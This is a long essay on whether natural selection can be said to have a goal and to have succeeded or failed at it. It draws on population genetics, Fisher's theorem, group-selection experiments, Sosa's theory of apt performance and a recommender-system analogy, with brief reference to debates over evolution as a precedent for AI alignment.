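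A commenter on Sotala's essay made this point more generally, saying that the old drives persist but their consequences have changed. Sotala answered by distinguishing two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weak version, which holds that a motive's original purpose does not control what the motive will do later, so behaviour may drift by an unknown amount when conditions change. The strong version holds that evolution shows the drift will be so large that the original goal becomes practically unrecognisable. Sotala rejects this version because most people still want children and put a lot of effort into having and raising them.

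The commenter replied that the worry about AI had only ever depended on the weak version. That may be right, since a designer has good reason to worry about a drift of unknown size. But the weak version does not show that evolution has already failed, because the drift might turn out to be small.

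## The view that natural selection has no goal, and what it does increase

Cannell thinks evolution succeeded and Soares thinks it failed, but both assume that it had a goal. Some writers reject that assumption. They argue that natural selection only makes some genes more common and others rarer. Since it has no plans, they see its results as no more a success or a failure than the shape of a coastline.

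### Breeding moths for lightness

Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* describes an imaginary breeder who likes light-coloured moths. A single gene controls the colour. It has a light version, B1, and a dark version, B2, and every moth carries two copies of it. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of B1 and look light, 16 have two copies of B2 and look dark, and 48 have one of each. The breeder lets all 36 light moths breed, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the dark ones, which happen to look light enough. Each of these 80 moths passes on 100 copies of the gene.

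| Version | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (light) | 120 | 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400 | 45 |
| B2 (dark) | 80 | 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600 | 32.5 |

B1's share of the copies rises from 60% to 67.5%. Sotala thinks it would be strange to say that the breeder was optimising for the moths' fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured B1. A breeder who preferred dark moths would have given B2 the higher fitness. Whatever a breeder selects for has the highest fitness by definition, so we can't infer what the breeder wanted from the fact that the fittest version spread.

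Peppered moths in England were mostly light until factory soot blackened some cities, where dark moths became more common because they were better camouflaged from birds. When the pollution cleared, light moths became the majority again. Sotala describes this as selection for lightness, then for darkness, then for lightness. Calling all of it "selection for fitness" hides these two reversals. He concludes that evolution never optimised humans for any single thing, only for many different traits at different times.

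A commenter replied that an objective can stay the same while the traits that serve it change. In each period, the colour that helped moths survive and reproduce became more common, so survival and reproduction are a better description of what selection favoured than a list of colours. The commenter agreed that "lightness" is the natural description of the breeder's objective, but thought the order of cause and effect was different in that case. The breeder picks a colour first and then decides which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colour is favoured.

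Another commenter made a similar point about fur. Selection favours long fur in a cold place and short fur in a warm one, but in both places it also favours the rule "grow long fur if it is cold, otherwise short", and some animals do follow such a rule. In principle, we could extend the rule to cover every possible environment, and following it would then amount to pursuing fitness, but no animal has a brain that could hold it.

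Sotala answered with the example of bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin is worth the energy it takes to make because it kills their competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, the toxin wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that have stopped making it. The antidote then becomes a waste too, and after it has gone the toxin is useful again. He contrasted this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose training always rewarded winning even as the winning tactics changed. The bacteria seemed to him more like a program that is rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

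The commenter has the stronger argument. At every stage, the bacteria that leave more descendants than their neighbours spread, and the toxin sometimes helps them do so. But Sotala is right that selection could shape our ancestors only through the particular traits that helped them at the time. This gives us reason to expect people to care about their children, as they do, but little reason to expect them to care about fitness itself.

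### Selecting without planning

A process can apply a consistent criterion without having a goal. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre gives the example of a program that searches for computer chip layouts with short delays. The program optimises, since its layouts are far better than random ones, but it has no preferences about what happens to the chips or to anything else in the world. TekhneMakre would reserve the term "goal" for things that prefer some long-run futures to others, as people do when they hope for a flourishing civilisation. Natural selection has no such preferences. If a gene is favoured now but will do damage in 50 generations, selection can't hold it back to prevent that damage.

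TekhneMakre therefore stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution and ended the dialogue with two new terms. An agent is *values-misaligned* with its maker if the maker has goals and the agent undermines them while pursuing its own. It is *selection-misaligned* with the process that produced it if that process selected strongly for one thing and the agent tries to achieve another.

Suppose a farmer breeds the dogs that bring back the most sheep, and gets dogs that simply love chasing. The dogs are selection-misaligned with the breeding, even while every sheep comes home. If they later chase the flock over a cliff, they are also values-misaligned with the farmer. TekhneMakre thinks that humans are like the dogs before the accident, except that there is no farmer whose plans they could spoil. Humans pursue things other than what selection favoured in their ancestors.

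Cannell disagreed, pointing out that engineers write evolutionary algorithms, which copy natural selection in software, and that these clearly optimise. He defined an optimiser's utility function as the direction in which it pushes a population, which for genetic evolution is towards fitness in the current environment. He suggested measuring this push by compression. Anyone who could predict which DNA sequences would be fit could greatly compress a record of all the DNA that has ever existed, which would be impossible if the sequences were random.

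TekhneMakre agreed that there is a push but denied that it shows which distant futures are better. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects the verdict on humans. If evolution's aim is only a direction in the current environment, it doesn't include any number of people that ought to exist by now. So TekhneMakre seems right that evolution neither succeeded nor failed as a planner. We can still compare what people pursue with what selection favoured, but Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagree about what selection favours. Cannell's score counts copies of human genes, while TekhneMakre looks at how common a person's genes are in the next generation relative to other people's.

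### A gene that spreads while its population shrinks

The number of copies of a gene and its relative frequency often rise together, but they don't have to. Suppose 10,000 animals reproduce without sex, so that offspring have the same genes as their parent. One in a hundred carries a gene A, which makes its carriers grab more food and spoil some of what is left. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries A. Each non-carrier leaves 1.2 − 0.5*p* offspring, and each carrier leaves 10% more than that. As A spreads, carriers and non-carriers both leave fewer offspring, but carriers always leave more than non-carriers.

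The ratio of carriers to non-carriers therefore rises by a factor of 1.1 in every generation. To go from 1% to 99% of the population, A has to take this ratio from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations needed is

ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 96.4,

so A passes 99% in generation 97.

| Generation | Share with A | Mean offspring | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.20 | 10,000 |
| 24 | 9% | 1.17 | about 600,000 |
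| 48 | 49% | 1.00 | about 6 million |
| 72 | 91% | 0.81 | about 420,000 |
| 97 | 99% | 0.77 | about 1,100 |

When every animal carries A, each leaves 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 offspring, so the population shrinks by 23% each generation and dies out about 27 generations later. Selection favoured A equally strongly throughout.

By generation 48, A had already made the population nine tenths smaller than it would otherwise have been. Without A, the population would have grown by 20% in every generation and reached about 63 million. But there were still 600 times as many animals as at the start, so someone who only counted them might credit selection with a success.

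Sotala takes a more natural example from a textbook. Some bushes that produce a lot of fruit evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The neighbours weaken and die, which leaves more water and nutrients for the new trees. Eventually there are only trees, which shade one another and spend energy on wood that could have gone into fruit, so they have fewer offspring than the bushes did. A plant that went back to being a bush wouldn't escape the problem, because the trees would shade it.

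Biologists call this *frequency-dependent* selection, because how well a type does depends on how common it and its rivals are. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives another example, the hawk-dove game. Animals meet in pairs over some resource. Two doves split it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight until one is hurt. In Grafen's version, each animal starts with five offspring, the whole resource adds 2.5, and losing a fight subtracts 5. If all the animals are doves, they average 6.25 offspring. A lone hawk among them gets 7.5, so hawks spread until they make up half of the population. By then, hawks and doves both average 5.625, so selection has lowered the average number of offspring by a tenth.

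### Fisher's theorem

These examples seem to contradict the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The theorem equates the rate of increase in a population's mean fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to rule out any fall in mean fitness. Biologists argued for decades about whether it was true. In 1972 George Price worked out what Fisher had probably meant. On Price's reading, the theorem is exactly true but covers only part of the change in mean fitness.

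Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains the idea with a version for separate generations:

Δ<sub>F</sub>*W̄* = σ²<sub>A</sub> / *W̄*

Here *W̄* is mean fitness. Each gene has an *average effect*, which is roughly how much an extra copy would change the fitness of a random individual. The *additive genetic variance*, σ²<sub>A</sub>, is the part of the variation in fitness we can predict by adding up these average effects. The left side is how much mean fitness would change if the genes changed in frequency but each kept its current average effect.

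We can check this at the point where half of the animals carry gene A. Carriers leave 1.045 offspring and non-carriers 0.95, so the mean is 0.9975. The variance is 0.00226, and dividing it by the mean gives a predicted gain of about 0.0023. In the next generation, A's share is 52.4%. If carriers and non-carriers still left as many offspring as before, the mean would be 0.0023 higher, as predicted. But because A is now more common, carriers leave only 1.032 offspring and non-carriers 0.938. This lowers the mean by 0.0125, for a net fall of about 0.010. The theorem holds exactly in every generation until the animals go extinct.

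Grafen thinks the part Fisher picked out is the part natural selection is responsible for. He argues that Darwin's process works without foresight, so we should judge it by the conditions at the moment it acts and leave out later changes in the genes' effects. He would also leave out changes that come only from how mating combines genes, since these can happen without any fitness differences. What remains can't be negative, and Grafen regards this as the mathematical form of Darwin's claim that selection is an improving process.

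One of his simulations keeps the population at a constant size, so mean fitness is exactly 1 every year, but the favoured gene still rises from 40% to 58.5% over five years. By Fisher's measure, selection adds about 0.01 to mean fitness each year, and other changes, mainly crowding, cancel this increase. Population size alone therefore doesn't show that selection is happening.

Birch objects that selection often causes the changes that Fisher's measure leaves out. In the example of gene A, only the spread of A reduced the animals' number of offspring, and A spread because selection favoured it. Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that Fisher's quantity might be the change due to selection acting in a constant environment, where a gene's environment includes all the other genes it meets. Birch replies that when genes interact or fitness depends on frequency, selection can't act in a constant environment,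 because it changes how common genes are, and that changes the environment.

Everyone agrees that mean fitness falls by 0.010 in the example. Much of the disagreement is over whether to attribute the loss of 0.0125 to selection or to something else. Birch's approach seems better for judging evolution as a designer, because a designer is responsible for the damage it causes, even if the damage comes later. But Grafen's account describes well what selection does at each moment, which is to favour the available variants that do best under present conditions, regardless of how those conditions will change as a result.

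### Whether selection maximises anything

Many biologists nevertheless treat selection as a process that maximises fitness, and this often works well. Birch asks whether they mean the average fitness of the population or the fitness of each individual given its options, and whether they are describing where evolution stops or only which way it moves.

Mean fitness reliably climbs to a peak in some simple models with one gene that has fixed effects on survival, random mating and no differences in fertility. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran showed that mean fitness can fall with only two genes, even when each combination of genes has a fixed fitness. A gene that does well in a parent's combination can do badly in the different combination a child inherits, and selection acts only on how well the gene's current carriers do.

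The claim about individuals fits the hawk-dove game better. Once half of the animals are hawks, none of them could do better by switching, given what the others do. But the claim doesn't fit sickle-cell anaemia well. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia and people with none lack the protection. Selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population, so some children always inherit a worse combination. Even if everyone had one copy of each version, the healthiest combination available, we would expect half of their children to inherit a worse one.

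Some theorists think such arrangements are only temporary. Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. A new mutation might someday protect people from malaria without causing anaemia, for instance, and the streetcar would then move on. Birch accepts that this could happen, but only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations turn up, and theory alone can't guarantee either condition.

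Birch also examines Grafen's earlier attempt to prove links between changes in gene frequency and optimal behaviour by individuals. He thinks the proofs are sound but concern a special state with no fitness differences and no feasible alternative that would do better. Evolution can stop at other states, as with sickle-cell anaemia, and it can move away from this one, as with the population where everyone has one copy of each version of the gene. Grafen had raised these cases himself. His 2018 paper sets aside the question of maximisation and defends only the weaker idea of improvement.

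Birch concludes that there may be no universal law of maximisation. He would rather look for the particular conditions under which selection produces traits close to the best available, and he thinks that finding such a trait is evidence that those conditions once held. General theory is therefore not enough to judge whether selection brought a human trait close to the best available for fitness, because that depends on the trait's history.

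### Muir's hens

Selection can be very good at increasing total output if it acts on whole groups. William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, began testing this in 1982. Hens in crowded cages peck and sometimes kill one another, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed hens with the same father together in one cage and then selected or rejected the whole family. Each cage held nine birds, according to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. For comparison, he kept a line of unselected hens in cages of their own.

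In generation 2 of the selected line, 68% of the hens died within a year. By generation 6 only 8.8% did, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 a year to 237. Most of the increase came from hens living longer, as average survival rose from 169 days in the year to 348, while the laying rate rose from 0.52 eggs a day to 0.68. Muir was most surprised by how quickly survival improved, with most of the gain made by the third generation.

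Retellings of this story usually add a second experiment. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, in the introduction to Prosocial World's interview with Muir, *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), describes a line bred from the most productive hen in each cage. These hens had done well by bullying the others, and after several generations their descendants were so aggressive that only three of the nine in a cage survived. The abstract of Muir's 1996 paper mentions no such line, only the unselected hens in single cages, so its figures can't show what breeding from the best individuals would have done.

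*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes experiments that compared selecting whole groups with selecting individuals. Michael Wade could raise or lower the size of flour beetle populations by selecting groups, but not by selecting individuals. Charles Goodnight got the same pattern with leaf area in the plant *Arabidopsis*.

Aarssen (2008), in *Group-Selection for 'Goodness'?*, doubts that Muir's hens became cooperative. He suspects that the best cages contained more timid birds, which lived on scraps and kept out of the way of a few bullies. Many small plants survive beneath a few large ones in a similar way. On his account, Muir was selecting a type of individual without knowing it. The published mortality and egg figures fit either explanation. Under either explanation, choosing by the cage's output changed which birds left descendants, and the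 cages then produced many more eggs. A breeder who wants eggs can select on the group's total, and what each hen is like then matters less.

### Groups and species in the wild

Nature has no breeder to do this. Animals that hold back from breeding leave fewer offspring than neighbours that don't, and selection within groups is "sensitive only to relative fitness", as Wilson writes in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. Yet until the mid-1960s, biologists often explained animal behaviour by the good of the group. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* cites the idea that a species lowers its birth rate in anticipation of a shortage. George Williams's book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* then helped turn the field towards explanations based on genes.

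*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* lists the conditions in which selection between groups can overcome this. Groups should be small and made up of close relatives, they should rarely exchange members, and a group that fails should die out with no survivors joining other groups. Most biologists think these conditions are too rare to explain much cooperation, though the debate continues. Muir told Prosocial World that his colleagues had laughed at his plan because they thought group selection had been debunked. He expected the plan to work because a breeder can control the size of each group, who is in it and who mates with whom.

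How far gene A spreads depends on migration. Suppose A appears on one of many islands, each with its own population of the animals. The population on that island dies out about 125 generations later. If few animals travel between islands, A disappears with its carriers and doesn't reach the other islands. But if migrants carry A from each affected island to more than one other island, on average, before its population dies out, A will spread through the whole archipelago.

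Species rarely exchange genes, so they are a bit like islands with almost no migration. Selection between species can therefore remove traits that ruin the species that carry them, and we should expect the species alive today to be those that have avoided such traits so far. But this selection is slow, because a species may go through many thousands of generations before it splits or dies out, while selection within the species acts in every generation. Extinction also removes only the worst failures. A species of 100,000 animals can last as long as one of a billion, so selection between species need not favour large populations.

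### What a large population can show

The growth of the human population shows that people have been leaving more than enough offspring to replace themselves. The margin was small for most of history. If there were five million people 10,000 years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, the population had to grow by an average of only about 1.9% per generation to reach eight billion. We can't infer from that average which genes became more common relative to others, or by how much.

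Most of the growth is also too recent for new genes to explain it. There were about one billion people in 1800, roughly nine generations ago. In that time, a gene with a 10% advantage goes from 1% of the population to about 2.3%. The population grew eightfold because of advances such as better farming, vaccines and clean water. It would have grown even if everyone had been genetically identical, with no differences for selection to act on.

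Cannell could fairly reply that evolved brains invented the vaccines, and that what people wanted did not prevent the growth. The numbers are also evidence that no gene as destructive as A has yet run its full course in our species. But selection could have favoured those brains because clever people had more children than their neighbours, whatever happened to the total. The growth would then be a side effect of that selection.

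The size of the human population could be more than a side effect of selection if larger groups regularly displaced smaller ones, and the groups differed genetically in ways that affected their size. Selection between groups would then have favoured traits that made populations large. We would need evidence about those groups to know whether this happened, because a count of the people alive today would be the same either way.

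## The view that success must come about through the aim

In ordinary life we often distinguish between succeeding at something and getting it by luck. A beginner who throws a dart with his eyes shut and hits the bull's-eye has got exactly what he wanted, but the throw doesn't show that he is good at darts. Some philosophers build a general account on this distinction, holding that an outcome is someone's achievement only if it came about through their aim and their skill. Someone who judges by results doesn't need to know why the human population grew, but someone who accepts this account does.

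### Accurate, adroit and apt

Ernest Sosa, who works on the theory of knowledge, has given this view an influential form. Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, judges an archer's shot by three conditions:

- The shot is *accurate* if it hits the target.
- It is *adroit* if it shows skill.
- It is *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit.

A shot can hit the target (be accurate) and show skill (be adroit) but still hit by luck, in which case it is not apt. Suppose a skilled archer releases an arrow that would normally hit the bull's-eye. A gust of wind blows it off course, and a second gust happens to blow it back, so it hits the bull's-eye.

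Sosa uses these conditions mainly to explain what knowledge is. He says that a belief aims at the truth and amounts to knowledge when it is true because the believer is competent. A quiz contestant who guesses correctly doesn't know the answer.

The conditions also apply to things without minds, so they are useful for judging optimisers. Sosa thinks hearts and thermostats have aims, although these aims, unlike ours, don't give them reasons to act. He told Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, that an aim can be a matter of function rather than intention, as when our senses represent what is around us. So a heart can succeed at pumping blood, and a recommender at raising viewing time.

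TekhneMakre may be right that natural selection has no preferences about the future, but Sosa's kind of aim doesn't require any. To call eight billion people a success in Sosa's sense, though, someone would have to show that producing large numbers was the function of something, not just a result.

An apt performance also doesn't have to do any good. Sosa points out that a murderer's shot can be excellent. He also imagines someone who shoots at an attacker's head, hits the shoulder instead and stops the attack. The shot was bad, but an accurate one might have been a terrible crime, because the attack didn't justify killing the attacker.

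### Davidson's climber

A simpler account would leave out skill and count an outcome as someone's success whenever their desire for it caused it. The philosopher Donald Davidson published the standard counterexample in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. In Brewer's version, the climber is exhausted, desperate to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening the hold would achieve this. The thought is so unnerving that the climber's grip loosens.

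The climber's wish caused what the climber wished for, but the climber never decided to let go and so did not drop the other man intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, meaning that a wish or intention causes the right outcome in the wrong way. The archer in the wind chose to shoot, and luck came in only afterwards, whereas the climber's case goes wrong earlier, between the wish and the loosening of the hand.

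The same thing could happen to a designer. Suppose a founder of the video service is so excited about teaching people Korean that she clicks on the wrong setting, which happens to promote subtitled dramas. Her wish to teach Korean helped cause viewers to learn it, but the outcome still matches her goal by coincidence. We therefore can't show that a designer succeeded just by tracing the outcome back to something the designer wanted.

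Sosa (2015), in *Mind-World Relations*, applies the idea of aptness to intentional action. He holds that an outcome comes about in the right way if it manifests the agent's competence. Hazlett (2015), in *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations*, explains manifestation with the example of a fragile glass. If the glass falls and shatters on the floor, it manifests its fragility. If someone who hates fragile things shatters it with a zap just as it lands, the glass breaks because it is fragile but does not manifest its fragility. According to Hazlett, Sosa thinks that convention separates the two cases. People share a sense of which conditions are normal, much as they share a sense of what is polite, though they may not be able to put it into words.

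This works better for archery than for recommenders. People have been shooting arrows for thousands of years and broadly agree on what a normal shot involves, but they don't agree on how a video service would normally teach a language.

### How much luck is too much

In *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?*, Greene offers a more definite test. He argues that luck on the way to the target doesn't cancel the archer's success if the archer's plan allowed for it.

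Suppose the arrow has to fly down a long tunnel with a fan on each side. Each fan has a 10% chance of coming on, and if both come on, the gusts cancel out. An archer who knows this can work out that a well-placed straight shot will hit if neither fan comes on or if both do. The chance of that is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The archer shoots straight, both fans come on, and the arrow swerves twice and hits the target. The arrow may have followed the same path as the one in Sosa's example, but Greene credits this hit to skill because the archer had included the double gust among the ways the arrow could hit. An archer who had assumed there would be no gusts would have been lucky.

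Greene makes the same argument about a poker player who calls a bet with a 95% chance of winning. The worst possible card turns up, and then an ace wins her the hand. The ace was lucky, but hands like this one make up part of the 95%, and she knew that when she called. But a plan cannot cover every kind of luck. If a dog catches the arrow and drops it on the target, the archer gets no credit, even if he foresaw this, because handling dogs is not part of archery.

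Greene's test is easier to apply to designers than Sosa's appeal to what is normal. Designers often leave a record of their plans, so we can look up how they expected to reach the result.

Sometimes luck affects whether a person gets the chance to succeed, but not how their skill produces the result. *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) describes an archer who picks one of several targets and hits it, unaware that forcefields protect all the others. He could easily have failed, but the hit was still an achievement because his skill produced it. Similarly, according to Greco's review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations* (2021), Sosa gives a baseball fielder full credit for a catch even if the lights could easily have failed. Sosa also recognises a more demanding kind of knowledge, which he calls *secure*, where the person's competence does not depend on such fragile conditions.

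Almost everything people do involves some chance, so anyone who thinks that a small element of chance cancels success must conclude that we achieve very little by our efforts. *Accomplishing accomplishment* compares this position to scepticism about knowledge, the view that we know very little.

### The chairman and the environment

Most people seem to agree that a welcome side effect earns little credit. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new program will increase profits and help the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about helping the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it helps the environment. Of the people who read this version, 77% said the chairman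 had not helped the environment intentionally.

The other participants read the same story with "harm" in place of "help". Of these participants, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people who read about a lieutenant who cared only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had done so intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Across the two experiments, participants rated the blame deserved at an average of 4.8 out of 6, but the praise deserved at only 1.4.

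These samples were small and consisted of people who happened to be in the park. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman experiment with 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. They found that 90.5% called the harm intentional but only 7.5% called the help intentional, a gap of 83 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's experiment. On a scale from 1 (none) to 6, participants gave the chairman an average of 5.18 for blame and 2.44 for praise.

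The gap was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among other Germans with similar characteristics, and about 11 points larger among managers. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory and say that their survey can't show how individuals reasoned.

People seem to blame someone for a bad effect that he foresaw and ignored, but to give him much credit for a good effect only if he was trying to bring it about. In *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*, Cova reviews several explanations of this difference. Some researchers think that people first decide how much praise or blame the person deserves, and that this affects whether they call the effect intentional. Richard Holton traces the difference to norms. On his account, a person violates a norm intentionally if he does so knowingly, but conforms to it intentionally only if he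 is guided by it, so that he would have acted differently if the norm had been different.

Others suspect that readers don't believe the chairman is indifferent and think he wants to harm the environment. Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle tested this with a chairman who is delighted to help. Readers thought he wanted to help about as much as they thought the original chairman wanted to do harm. But only 56% said he had helped intentionally, while 87% said the original chairman had done harm intentionally. Beliefs about what the chairman wants can therefore explain only part of the difference.

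All these results concern how people use the word "intentionally", and Knobe says that ordinary language does not settle the matter. It is a particularly poor guide to success. The chairman wanted and got profit in both stories. If an effect counted as his success whenever most people called it intentional, he would also have succeeded at harming the environment, which he never set out to do. When people call an effect intentional, they may be judging what they can blame him for as well as what he was trying to do. A designer can be responsible for foreseeable damage without having succeeded at causing it.

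The chairman also knew about the side effect in advance. Nobody at the video service predicted that its users would learn Korean, and natural selection can't predict anything, so we can't infer from the survey how people would judge either case.

### Four ways to end up teaching Korean

Whether the founders of the video service succeeded at teaching people something depends on how their users came to learn Korean.

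In one version of the story, the engineers chose subtitled minutes as the proxy because of language-test results. The recommender succeeds at raising subtitled minutes. The founders have succeeded at teaching Korean since the first users began to learn from the subtitled programmes, because those users learned in the way the engineers had relied on.

The verdict would be different if the engineers had misread the evidence, and people who watch subtitled video did better on tests only because keen language students choose to watch it. Other users would then learn very little from watching more of it. If they learned Korean anyway, because they had all become fans of the same Korean band and signed up for evening classes, the founders would be like the archer whose arrow blew back on course.

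Choosing a proxy also resembles choosing when to shoot. A hunter, unlike an archer in a competition, has to decide which shots are worth taking. Sosa describes a huntress, Diana, who takes a long shot in poor visibility and a strong wind and hits her prey through skill. The shot is apt, but she chose it badly. Similarly, engineers who picked subtitled minutes because of one small survey might succeed and still deserve criticism for taking the risk.

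In the original story, the recommender maximises all viewing minutes, and nobody at the firm has realised that subtitled dramas reliably teach people some Korean. The recommender succeeds at raising viewing time from the start, and so do the founders, who want the advertising income. On Sosa's account, nobody succeeds at teaching Korean at any point in the year. The founders want people to learn, but their hope doesn't influence what the recommender keeps. This verdict is probably the hardest to accept, because reliable results look like the results of skill.

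A one-off accident could have the same effect. Suppose the recommender promotes action films, and an employee mixes up some files, so that a lesson from a Korean course plays before every film. Many users sit through it, and the mistake is corrected after a month. The recommender may have succeeded at raising viewing time, but nobody succeeded at teaching Korean, during that month or afterwards.

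The founders could also start with the dramas and discover the benefit later. At the end of the year, they see how much Korean their users have learned. An engineer offers them a new recommender that would add viewing minutes by replacing the dramas with English-language films. They turn it down because they want people to go on learning. The old recommender hasn't changed and still measures only minutes, but the founders have now chosen it for its effect on learning. They succeed at teaching Korean from that decision onwards. The first year's learning was still luck, since a decision made at the end of the year could not have caused it.

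Even if the founders noticed the learning and were pleased, it would still be a side effect if they kept the recommender only because it made money. Holton's idea of guidance suggests asking whether they would have replaced the recommender if people had stopped learning from it. Biologists ask a similar question about traits that spread for one effect and persist because of another.

### Why a designer might care

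One of the founders might say that she wanted people to learn Korean, they have learned it, and she doesn't care why. Plato raised the same difficulty about knowledge. A traveller with a true belief about where Larissa is will get there just as well as one who knows.

Sosa replies that anyone who aims at something also aims to bring it about, so a lucky result leaves part of the aim unfulfilled. This is convincing for an archer, who would be annoyed if a friend stuck the arrow in the target by hand, but less so for someone who wants to help other people. A doctor who was disappointed that her patient had recovered without her would have her priorities wrong. *Aiming at aptness* (2019) raises a similar worry about Sosa's theory of belief, namely that aiming at aptness is too self-directed and closer to a vice than a virtue.

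*Achievements, Luck and Value* argues that achievements are valuable for their own sake. It compares two lives that feel the same from the inside. In one, a person has a happy marriage and does well at work. In the other, the marriage rests on a lie that never comes out, and colleagues cover up the person's mistakes. Most of us would much prefer the life with real achievements. But this is a reason to want achievements of our own, and it gives the users no reason to care whether their Korean was the founders' achievement. Hazlett argues more generally, against Sosa, that it can be useful to distinguish skilled successes from lucky ones without either being better, just as we distinguish hawks from handsaws.

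A more practical reply is that the reason for a result affects whether it will happen again. Suppose the founders now want to teach people Spanish. If users learned Korean from subtitled dramas, the founders should buy some subtitled Spanish dramas. But if users learned it because of a mix-up with the files, running the same recommender again will not teach anyone Spanish. The founders can't tell from the good Korean test results which of these was the cause.

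This is a good reason to find out how a result came about, but it doesn't fully support Sosa's view. A result is likely to happen again if a stable mechanism produces it, whether or not anyone aimed at it. Founders who only want the result to happen again should care a great deal about the difference between the unplanned dramas and the mixed-up files. But there is no difference between them on Sosa's account, because nobody succeeded at teaching in either case.

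The founders' aim matters more when conditions change. Suppose the service adds automatic dubbing, and most users switch off the subtitles. They watch as many dramas as before but stop learning Korean. A recommender that maximises viewing minutes will keep promoting the dramas because viewing time hasn't fallen. Founders who kept the recommender because users were learning have a reason to check the test results and replace it. How often outcomes stop matching goals in this way is an empirical question.

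If nobody will ever try to repeat a result or keep it going, it seems reasonable for the designer not to care why it happened. But Cannell and Soares need to know why human evolution turned out as it did, because they both use it as a precedent for what other optimisers will do.

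## Which effects of a trait were selected for

The founders of the video service could read their recommender's code to find out what it measured. Natural selection has no code, so a biologist who finds a useful trait has to work out whether it spread because of that usefulness. Parents' attachment to their children clearly benefits the children, but showing that attachment spread because of this benefit takes more evidence.

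### From Paley to Williams

The English clergyman William Paley argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that living things must have had a designer. Anyone who finds a watch on a heath will conclude that somebody made it, because its parts work together to tell the time and would not if arranged differently. Paley thought the eye supported the same conclusion. Its lenses are transparent, though most of the body is opaque. A black membrane lies behind them at exactly the distance where an image forms, and a large nerve runs from the membrane to the brain. He considered it absurd to attribute all this to chance.

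Darwin showed how many parts suited to one task could arise without a designer, but people kept inferring a trait's purpose from its benefits. George Williams, whose 1966 book helped turn biologists against explanations based on the good of the group, wanted stricter rules for identifying functions. In the book's chapter *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, he quotes Paley's account of the eye and says he knows no better illustration of how to recognise a function. Paley's evidence was the close fit between many separate parts and one task. Williams kept that standard but attributed the fit to natural selection instead of a designer.

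He would not accept a benefit as evidence by itself. His rule is that nobody should call an effect a function without showing that it comes from design rather than happenstance, where "design" means a history of selection. A benefit without such a history is *fortuitous*. His examples include:

- A fox runs along its own tracks in the snow. Its paws flatten the snow and make each trip easier, but, as Dawkins explains in *Foxes in the Show*, paws can't help flattening snow, and it would be wrong to call them adaptations for doing so.
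- Earthworms improve the soil. Their guts evolved because they feed the worm, and the soil benefits as a side effect.
- A flying fish that has glided over the waves falls back into the water, which keeps it alive. Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, point out that no weightless fish ever competed with fish that had mass, so selection had nothing to do with it.

Under these rules, Williams accepts that turtles come ashore to lay eggs, but not that lemmings go into the water to kill themselves. The turtle digs a nest and has organs for making eggs. A drowned lemming may leave more food for the others, but lemmings have no mechanism for drowning themselves.

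Williams also noticed how easily people can redescribe an effect as a benefit. One generation saw mountain lions killing deer as proof of nature's cruelty. A later generation saw the same killing as nature's kindness because it saved deer from starvation, although both prospects were painful for the deer.

His method was less strict than his rule. He assumed that an investigator can usually see functional design by intuition, but admitted that this sometimes fails. For example, people watched birds sing for centuries without fully understanding why they sing, and mistook the large front fins of the "flying" gurnard, a bottom-dwelling fish, for wings.

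### Sober's toy

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a children's toy to separate two meanings of "selected". Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, describes the toy as a closed container divided by several disks, with holes that get smaller from the top disk to the bottom one. The balls inside come in three sizes, each with its own colour. When someone shakes the toy, the large red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the small green ones reach the bottom.

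Suppose the aim of the game is to reach the bottom. Then there has been selection *of* green balls and *of* small balls, since they are the same balls, but selection *for* smallness only. The balls got through because of their size, and a small red ball would have fallen just as far.

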